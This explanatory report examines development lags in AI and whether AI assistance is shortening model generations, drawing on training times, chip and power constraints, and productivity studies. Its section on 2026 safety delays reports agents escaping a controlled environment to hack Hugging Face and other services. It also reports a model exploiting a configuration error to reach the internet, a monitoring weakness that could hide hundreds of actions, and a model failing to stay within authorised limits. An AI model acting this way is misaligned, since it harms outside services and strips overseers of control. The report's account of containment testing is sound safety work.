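Forethought estimated the lag in each of its three loops in March 2025.

| Loop | Main delay | Length | Faster parts | Slower parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model | About 3 months | Better prompts and tools, fine-tuning | Collecting data from physical experiments |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories and making enough chips | Many months | New designs for existing factories | New chip-printing machines, materials science |
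| Chip production | Building factories | Years | Final assembly of a factory | Making the machines that make its machines |

Factories can often start printing a new chip design within weeks, but the first few chips add little to the world's supply. Forethought estimates that it takes about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist, based on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about every 12 months. In August 2026, Nvidia reported that its total revenue had grown at about the same rate, rising 106% in a year. Revenue is only a rough guide to the number of chips, since prices change. A company could also get enough chips for one large training run sooner by buying a bigger share of the supply.

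Lags vary even more within the loops than between them. The top of Ord's range is decades, for replacing extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the most advanced chips. EUV itself took more than 30 years to go from a demonstration of the principle in Japan in the mid-1980s to mass production of chips around 2019.

Forethought doesn't expect the slowest part of each loop to set its pace. One reason is that slow parts such as materials science contribute only a little to each year's progress. Another is that the fast parts will improve AI first, and better AI will then shorten the slow ones. The second reason is weaker, because much of the time needed to build a factory or test a material isn't spent thinking.

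Forethought also guesses that better software alone could multiply effective computing power by about 10 trillion before reaching physical limits, and that better chip technology could multiply it by another million. Effective computing power counts better software as if it were extra chips. These guesses are extremely rough, but if the software figure is even roughly right, years of fast progress could happen between one generation of chip factories and the next.

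### The stages of a software generation

A new model usually goes through five stages, though they often overlap.

| Stage | What happens | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers look for better training methods and try them on small models | 9 to 21 months, if it doesn't overlap with training |
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data | About 3 months |
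| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success | Much less than pretraining in early 2025, but growing |
| Safety testing | Staff and outside testers look for dangerous abilities and behaviour | Weeks to months |
| Release | The company gives customers access | Days to weeks |

The research figure of 9 to 21 months is the gap between leading models minus training time. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson puts the gap at one to two years and training at about three months. Research on a single idea may take much less time, since researchers can test a small change in days and add it to the next training run.

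Reinforcement learning may become harder to shorten as tasks get longer. Suppose a model needs 100 successive updates, each based on how the latest version performs, and each attempt at a task takes a day. Training then takes at least 100 days, no matter how many chips the company has. Engineers can save time by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, but those attempts use a slightly outdated version of the model.

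The time spent on safety testing has varied a lot. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, when its staff had probably been using it for only a few weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that the company was already running Astra on 7 August, when it decided the model might have critical hacking abilities and tightened its monitoring.

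The programmer Willison (2026) guesses that OpenAI's staff got access to Astra in late July. He bases this on a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI coding agents, which rose from around $150 in July to about $600 by late August. Other changes could explain the rise, such as better tools for running many agents at once. If he is right, Astra went from internal use to release in about six weeks. For recursive self-improvement, the date internal use began matters more than the release date.

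### Does every new model need months of training?

If research takes 12 months and training takes three, a generation takes 15 months. If AI systems did the research ten times as fast but training still took three months, a generation would take 4.2 months. The retraining objection to a software intelligence explosion is that training would still take three months even if research were instant.

Davidson replies that better software can shorten training too. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, a company can use it to train a better model in the same three months, or an equally good model in six weeks.

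He estimates that software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though it could be as few as two times or more than ten. Halving the training time as well would take one more doubling, so acceleration would take about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise speed up very quickly. If one doubling were enough to double the pace, the extra one would make the process take twice as long.

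That calculation assumes training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also modelled a more sudden change, in which AI takes over all AI research while training still takes 100 or 30 days. At first, software improves about ten times as fast as it did in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in his model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
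|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | – | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take three to three and a half times as long. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or companies find large improvements that need no retraining.

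Even these delays may be too short. In Davidson's model, half the computing power goes into continuously updating the existing AI, so each discovery starts to help immediately. A company that trained each new AI from scratch would have to wait for the whole training run to finish. Davidson's model also has no minimum training time, which is why capability can become infinite. Davidson calls the work a rough note and its conclusions tentative.

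Shortening training also uses up efficiency gains that could otherwise make the model better. Cutting a run from three months to one week on the same chips requires a 13-fold gain in efficiency to produce an equally good model. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months. At that rate, a company would have to devote all its gains from nearly two years to speed. If AI research cut the doubling time to a month, the company would need less than four months of gains.

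So far, companies have mostly used their efficiency gains to train more capable models. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors for Astra, in its largest training run yet, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But Eth and Davidson argue that companies choose the length of a run by weighing the value of finishing early against the price of computing power. If progress became so fast that models were soon out of date, finishing early would be worth much more. In their example, runs take two months and efficiency improves 30-fold. A company could cut the run to a third of its length, about 20 days, and still have a tenfold gain to use on a larger model.

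How far this can go depends partly on whether engineers can divide the work among enough chips. Training is a long series of small adjustments to the model's weights, each starting from the result of the one before. More chips can speed up each adjustment, but they have to exchange data, and eventually the exchange takes longer than the calculation. Davidson's estimate assumes this isn't a problem, and he says retraining could slow an explosion much more if it is.

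Companies can also improve a model without retraining it, for example by giving it better tools or more time to think. Forethought cites an Epoch estimate that some of these methods improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 30 times more computing power would. Effective computing power had recently been growing about tenfold a year, so that gain equals roughly 8 to 18 months of progress at that rate. A company could test some of these methods within a day. But the best ones will eventually run out, and training time would then limit progress again.

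The objection is therefore strong against an explosion that takes a few weeks, but weaker against one that takes two years. Eth and Davidson call the question open, since every route that avoids long training runs might fail, or models might stop improving if companies keep shortening the runs.

### What release dates show

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The first gap was 29 months and the second was 13, so a generation might now take less than half as long as it did.

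But the gap between numbered models depends on how companies name them. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5. o1 was arguably a bigger change than some models with a new whole number, because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. If OpenAI had called it "GPT-5", the gap after GPT-4 would have been about 18 months.

The gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus models depends on which releases we count. Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and Opus 5 in July 2026, 14 months later. Anthropic released versions 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 in between, so the average gap across all these releases was about ten weeks. Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026, two months after Opus 5.

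Two months is less than the three that Forethought gives for training a leading model. Either Anthropic started training Opus 5.5 before it released Opus 5, or it improved an existing model without starting from scratch. We can't tell which from the release dates, but the difference matters for recursive self-improvement. If their training overlapped, Opus 5 may have contributed little to Opus 5.5, whereas if Anthropic built Opus 5.5 from Opus 5, improvements are passing from one model to the next within a couple of months.

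Release gaps can therefore be shorter than the generation time. A company with six teams that each take a year to develop a model could release one every two months. If each team needed the previous year's model to begin, the generation time would still be a year.

They can also be longer than the generation time, since companies use models and methods that they haven't released. An AI system might find a better training method in May that researchers use in June, months before customers see any result. Large releases combine many improvements made at different times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "brings together years of research" on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making AI behave as intended). Some of that work must have begun before GPT-5 came out.

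The gaps also don't measure how much better each model is. If a company replaced one large yearly release with six small ones, the gaps would be six times shorter even if progress stayed the same. A better measure would record when researchers first used each new model or method in their own work, and when that work first improved a later model. Only the companies have these records, so having them report generation times, as Ord proposes, could provide more information about the lags than any list of release dates.

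### Delays from safety work in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that after discovering on 20 July that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training.

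This and later safety problems led to several delays:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October |
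| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in September |

Some work continued during these pauses. In August, OpenAI carried on with smaller training runs and tests, and it resumed some other work after its engineers had moved it to more secure systems, starting with safety research. But a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI wrote that the new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

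The September pause followed a similar but smaller incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. To test its repairs, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that some of these flaws let agents escape and reach the live internet.

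This pause affected the feedback loop more directly than a late release would have, because OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models internally and its researchers couldn't use them to develop the next ones. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra mainly delayed customers' access to it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, which might also have made researchers more reluctant to rely on it.

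The two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted 25 days altogether, which is about a third of the time between 20 July and 1 October but short compared with the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra. Pauses of the same length would matter much more if generations became shorter. An 11-day pause adds about 3% to a generation that takes 13 months, but it would add more than a third to one that takes a month and more than double the length of one that takes a week.

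Some of the new safety work slows every run a little. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the inference it monitors, which means running models rather than adjusting their weights. If a ten-week run consisted entirely of monitored inference and the company had no spare chips, it would take 12 weeks instead. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. Half an hour hardly matters in a three-month run, but people would have trouble keeping up with frequent alarms in a process that improved itself every few minutes.

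AI could also shorten the safety work. OpenAI expects its models to soon do most security work, and the agents that tested its repairs may be one reason the September pause lasted only 11 days. But a short pause doesn't prove a system is secure. On 22 October, METR and the safety group Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

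All these delays came from company decisions, so they are a poor guide to how fast AI development could go. A company that feared losing to a rival might decide differently. OpenAI said on 6 September that it would slow or stop development again if it found the risk unacceptable, and it did so two weeks later.

### Chips, factories and electricity

Nvidia has aimed since 2024 to release new AI chips every year. Each chip takes longer than a year to develop, so Nvidia's engineers work on several generations at once. Once designed, an advanced chip spends roughly three or four months in the factory, going through hundreds of steps one after another. So even if an AI system produced a perfect chip design in an afternoon, the chip would not improve the next AI system for several months.

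New factories take much longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, announced its first large factory in Arizona in May 2020, began building it in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024. TSMC builds faster in Taiwan, so part of those four and a half years came from building in a new place. Factories also need machines from suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, which would have to expand too if chipmakers wanted many more factories.

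Forethought thinks that robots might eventually double the number of chips within days, and points out that fruit flies, which have small brains, can double their numbers that quickly. It concedes that a fly's brain can't run different kinds of software as a chip can. Flies also find their food ready-made, while a chip factory depends on thousands of specialised suppliers. The comparison suggests that physics allows very fast production, but it is little help in predicting how soon anyone could achieve it.

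Data centres can be much quicker to build than chip factories. Elon Musk's xAI says it built the first part of its Colossus data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 Nvidia processors, in 122 days in 2024. It saved time by using an empty factory and generating some of its own electricity with gas turbines. A company that needs a new building and a large grid connection usually takes longer.

Getting electricity can take the longest. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power plant completed in 2023 had taken almost five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. Companies can avoid some of this wait by building near existing plants or buying their own turbines, but turbine makers have long waiting lists too. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company was short of powered buildings and might end up with chips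 it couldn't plug in.

AI chips also need large amounts of fast memory, which was already scarce before 2026. In October 2025, the South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix said customers had booked all the memory chips it would produce in 2026. New memory factories take years to build, so higher prices can determine who gets the existing chips long before they increase the supply.

A company can order chips, put up a building and apply for power at the same time, so these delays don't simply add up. If the chips take one year, the building six months and the power three years, the data centre opens after three years. Faster chip design wouldn't bring that date forward. But the company can keep training new models on the chips it already has while it waits, so hardware delays limit the size of its models more than the number of times it can improve them.

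## Has AI assistance shortened development so far?

AI assistance has made many individual tasks much faster and increased the amount of software people write. Whole projects have sped up much less, and nobody has shown that a new generation of AI models takes less time to develop because of AI. Some people at AI companies think this has begun to change.

### Doubling a company's output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that the author asks colleagues to check before merging it into the main version of a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January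 2024 to April 2026.

The average developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it. They then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. Only about 12% came when a developer first started using the tools, and the rest built up over months of use.

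The exact figure is uncertain because the company didn't assign AI tools at random. Other statistical methods put the average gain over the whole period between 14% and 42%, and the lowest estimates could be due to chance. But the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

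As with the drug companies, output rose but individual projects didn't become quicker. The company merged more pull requests a month, but those it labelled as written by AI took 22% longer to get from the first saved change to merging than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They may have been more complicated in ways the researchers couldn't measure, but a shortage of reviewers probably explains much of the delay. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

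The company coped mainly by letting AI check the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though this measure would miss many kinds of fault.

Some open-source projects have avoided the delay by checking less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that pull requests by people working with AI closed faster than those by people or AI alone, and that most of them closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappears when each contributor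 is given equal weight, so a few very active people may account for it. The delay for AI-written code therefore depends partly on how carefully people want to check it.

The company in the first study was also unusually well suited to AI assistance. It paid for as much AI as its developers wanted, and much of its code was new. AI raised output by about 44% in code collections the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which could be chance. He and colleagues therefore treat their result as closer to an upper limit than an industry average. They also cite an experiment in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source developers 19% slower on mature projects. The company's gain was also smaller in its older code.

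### From code to finished software

The gains from AI shrink as code gets closer to being a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

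They looked at three kinds of tool, which appeared between 2022 and 2026. Autocomplete suggests code as someone types, interactive agents write code alongside a developer, and autonomous agents finish a task on their own. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

| What developers produce | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
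| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. AI can write code, but people still have to decide which code belongs together, check it and prepare a version for users. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, neither can replace the other, and below 1, even unlimited amounts of one input bring only a limited gain.

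For example, suppose AI-written code and human effort start out equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the amount of AI-written code would raise output by 21%, and an infinite amount would raise it by only 26%. The limit comes from the work people still have to do, so better AI could still help by taking over more of it.

The extra releases may not have reached many users. Since mid-2025, developers have added new apps faster to the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and somewhat faster to Google Play. But total use of new apps during their first three months hasn't increased in any of these stores. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them. The data don't show which explanation is right.

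Counting releases could also understate the gain, because each release might contain more improvements than before. The figures also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of the code for training AI models. So although the 1.3-fold gain in releases is a good reason not to measure progress by lines of code, it may be too low for AI research.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

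The port of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, is a striking case of AI shortening a whole project. Bun was about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and memory bugs kept making it crash. Another language, Rust, prevents many such bugs automatically. Sumner (2026), who created Bun, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate the whole program into Rust in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

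At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Some translated files, while others saw only the resulting changes and were told to find reasons they were wrong. The copies added about 800,000 lines of code on the first full day, but at first none of it worked. They spent most of the next ten days getting the program to start and then to pass its tests. Even with AI doing nearly all the work, checking and repairing the code took much longer than writing it.

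When Sumner merged the code, he was confident enough to commit to the new version but not yet to release it to all of Bun's users. It went into regular use on 17 June, inside Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. A month later, Willison found signs of it in his own copy of Claude Code, while the latest full release of Bun was still the old version. Bun (2026) announced the public release on 20 August.

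The speed-up therefore depends on which step we count as the end of development. The table is based on the assumptions that, without AI, three engineers would have taken 365 days to write the new version, and that the steps after merging would have taken as long as they did with AI.

| Clock stops | With AI | By hand | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged, 14 May | 11 days | 365 days | 33 times |
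| Regular use in Claude Code, 17 June | 45 days | 399 days | 9 times |
| Public release, 20 August | 109 days | 463 days | 4 times |

The fourfold figure may be too low, because the August release contained many unrelated features that could have delayed it. But the one-year figure is Sumner's own estimate, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The port also introduced 19 known bugs, which the team later fixed.

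The task suited AI unusually well because the old program showed exactly what the new one had to do, and Claude could test its work against more than a million separate checks. Most research has neither a working example to match nor tests like these. Sumner says that without AI the team would never have attempted the port, because it would have had to stop improving Bun for a year. In such cases AI makes a project worth doing, and a comparison of development times doesn't capture that benefit.

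### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published more about AI's effect on its research than most of its rivals have. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the rise in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

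The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer guide to speed. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions, or small units of code, in more than 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions in the United States but had increased programmers' output by only 3.6%. AI can write a large share of code and save little time if programmers would have written that code nearly as fast themselves.

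In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report, cites research showing that it is hard to get accurate answers to surveys like this. It also argues that Anthropic's report overlooks the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all of it.

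The most dramatic figure comes from a test that Anthropic gives to each new model. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible without changing its results. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

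These numbers measure how fast the finished program runs, not how much time Claude saves the people working with it. They also depend on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. Comparing the models is more informative, and it shows that Claude became much better at this kind of task within a year.

Open-ended research is harder to test. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the problem of getting a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the strong model's performance with weak supervision and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not work as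 well on full-size models.

An outside test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents managed all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that agents can finish experiments quickly and still fail to produce research that an expert would accept.

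Choosing what to do next is part of this difficulty. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and had its models suggest alternatives. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. These results don't show that AI chooses better than people in general, but they suggest that it can already help researchers avoid some wasted experiments, which could save more time than running each experiment faster.

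### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for work that AI does with no human involved. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none had reached level 5.

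IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages in July and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each one was. Anthropic's product therefore rated its own contribution, and no outsider has yet repeated the ratings.

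The index also measures who does the work, not how long it takes. If Claude leads a task that takes three days because an experiment has to run that long, the task may be no faster than before. A supervisor might also need so long to check the result that Claude saves little time. The jump from under 1% to 26% is good evidence that Anthropic works differently now, but only indirect evidence that it works faster.

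### How much could these gains shorten a generation?

Amdahl's formula for the effect of speeding up part of a project shows how large gains on some tasks can produce only small gains overall. The table gives the share of the original elapsed time that the accelerated tasks must have taken for the whole project to go twice as fast.

| Speed-up of the affected work | Share of elapsed time needed to double overall speed |
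|---|---|
| 2 times | 100% |
| 4 times | 67% |
| 10 times | 56% |
| 52 times | 51% |
| Unlimited | 50% |

If AI made one part of research 52 times as fast, research as a whole would go at least twice as fast only if that part had taken up about 51% or more of the time. Speeding up that part 52-fold instead of 10-fold makes little difference to the overall pace, and how much of the work AI can speed up matters much more.

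For example, a model generation might take 12 months of research followed by three months of training. If engineers could make real training 52 times as fast, which Anthropic does not claim, training would take less than two days. The generation would still take about 12 months, so development would be only 1.24 times as fast.

Taken literally, the survey would imply a much larger speedup. If all the research went four times as fast, it would take three months instead of 12, and the generation would take six months instead of 15. But researchers spend part of their time waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. If half of the 12 months is spent waiting and AI speeds up only the other half, the generation takes 10.5 months and development is 1.4 times as fast. Staff could therefore be right that they produce four times as much, even though new models arrive only a little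 sooner.

Anthropic's index allows a similarly wide range of speedups. Suppose its percentages were shares of elapsed time, and the 26% of work that Claude leads went ten times as fast. If the roughly 64% at level 3, which people and AI do together, went twice as fast, the work as a whole would go 2.2 times as fast, but if that share went only 20% faster, the figure would be 1.5. The overall speedup therefore depends more on how much the shared work speeds up than on the 26% that attracted the headlines.

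Anthropic judged in September 2026 that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That is consistent with its staff's experience and with a fairly large speed-up, such as progress 1.5 times as fast. One reason may be code review, the same bottleneck that the software company ran into. Anthropic says that its people can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it, and it now has Claude check every proposed change. When it tested these checks on old code, it found that they would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Many of the rest would still need human reviewers.

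### Has AI progress begun to accelerate?

Some leaders of AI companies think AI assistance has shortened development. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set its priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed someone to step in.

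Anthropic also says AI models are improving at an accelerating rate. It points to METR's estimate of the length of tasks AI can complete, which used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. If the trend holds, by 2027 AI could complete tasks that take a person weeks.

Epoch combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This is good evidence that progress became faster on one measure, but weaker evidence that AI caused the change. Claude Code did not appear until February 2025, and until then Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so AI assistance came too late to explain the start of the faster trend. The reasoning training that OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024 is a more likely cause.

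Since then, Epoch's index has risen fairly steadily, by about 14 or 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. If AI assistance had doubled the pace of progress at the start of that period, we might have expected about 30 points a year. The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar case in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

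Looking at a single model can easily give a different impression. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress on the same index within two months when it developed Mythos Preview, and raises the possibility that this is the start of a faster trend. But companies release models in steps, so any short period that includes a large step will show fast progress. By September, the best score was still close to the earlier trend.

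AI may have contributed to progress even if the index rose steadily. Research tends to get harder as a field advances, so progress might have slowed without AI. For example, if each year's advance takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and AI assistance multiplies the amount of research by 1.5 each year, AI keeps progress from slowing but doesn't speed it up, and the index rises steadily. AI companies have also bought far more chips over the same period, which makes it difficult to tell how much of any year's progress came from AI research and how much from spending.

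As with Lienhard's technologies, the measured rate of progress depends on the scale. If later points on Epoch's index are harder to gain, a constant number of points a year could still mean that progress is speeding up.

AI companies hold most of the data needed to settle the question. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast how far AI will automate AI research, and that nearly all the inside information comes from what companies choose to release. Anthropic's index is more detailed than most such releases. But even a company with complete records of who did each task would have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

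Development lags also delay the evidence of any speedup. Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research in February 2026 and about a quarter of it in August, but much of the work behind the models released that September had begun earlier. If a generation takes about 15 months, the full effect of the change would not show up in new models until late 2027. The steady index is therefore good evidence against the claim that AI had doubled the pace of progress by 2025, but much weaker evidence against a speedup in research that began in the summer of 2026.

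## Would a very large number of AI researchers shorten the lags?

A very large number of AI researchers would probably shorten the research stage of AI development, because they could do much of that work in parallel. They would help much less with experiments that have to be run one after another. The effect also depends on whether companies have enough chips to test the new ideas. Finally, it depends on how well AI systems can divide up a problem, which nobody seems to have measured.

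### From thousands to millions

Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one company's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI systems become as good as experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives an older and rougher estimate of about a million, assuming 140,000 copies of a human-level system that work around the clock and more efficiently than people.

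The number of AI researchers could grow quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calculates that if effective computing power keeps growing about tenfold a year, companies could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. That increase could make up for a decline as large as the one Thorstad notes in semiconductors, where research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 as good ideas became harder to find.

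Most models assume that each doubling of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by the same factor. In these models, speed is proportional to *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of researchers and λ is the parameter in Ord's growth model that accounts for duplicated work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 3/4 for research in the whole economy, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.68 times as fast.

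This assumption gives strange results for very large numbers of researchers. With a λ of 3/4, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress 178 times as fast, and 12 months of research would take two days. Another thousandfold increase would cut that to 17 minutes, which is hardly enough time to run a serious experiment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests one way to correct for this. AI researchers might do the most easily divided work first, so that adding more researchers later helps less.

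The usual assumption also implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

### Trammell's ceiling

In July 2026 Trammell proposed a model in which the number of useful researchers has a ceiling at any given time. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology", his term for whatever lets people divide research, do the parts at the same time and recombine the results. Effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology. If a company's tools and methods let 10,000 researchers work usefully at once, doubling its researchers from 3,000 to 6,000 would help, but doubling them from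 three million to six million would add nothing until the tools improved.

His example is a factory where robots build robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulation of the production line would let them test many changes at once, and better robots might later rebuild the whole factory much faster. The ceiling therefore depends on the tools available at the time and is not a permanent physical limit.

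Trammell describes three possible cases after AI has automated research:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the number of effective researchers grows, so there is an explosion if the usual models predict one.
2. It improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, so there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
3. It improves just fast enough to keep growth exponential, so automation may raise the growth rate but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

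In a simplified version of the model, *A* is the level of technology, *N* is the number of AI researchers, and *P* is the largest number who can work usefully at once. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to the smaller of *N* and *P*, divided by *A* because research gets harder as technology advances. Suppose *N* quadruples each time *A* doubles, *N* and *P* start out equal, and the first doubling of *A* takes about a year.

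| Growth in *P* when technology doubles | Time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times or more | Half as long as the last | 2 years |
| 2.8 times | 29% shorter than the last | 3.3 years |
| 2 times | Always a year | 10 years |

If *P* grew less than twofold, progress would slow no matter how many researchers there were. This version also leaves out delays. If each round took some minimum time, progress would not become infinite by a fixed date, even in the first case.

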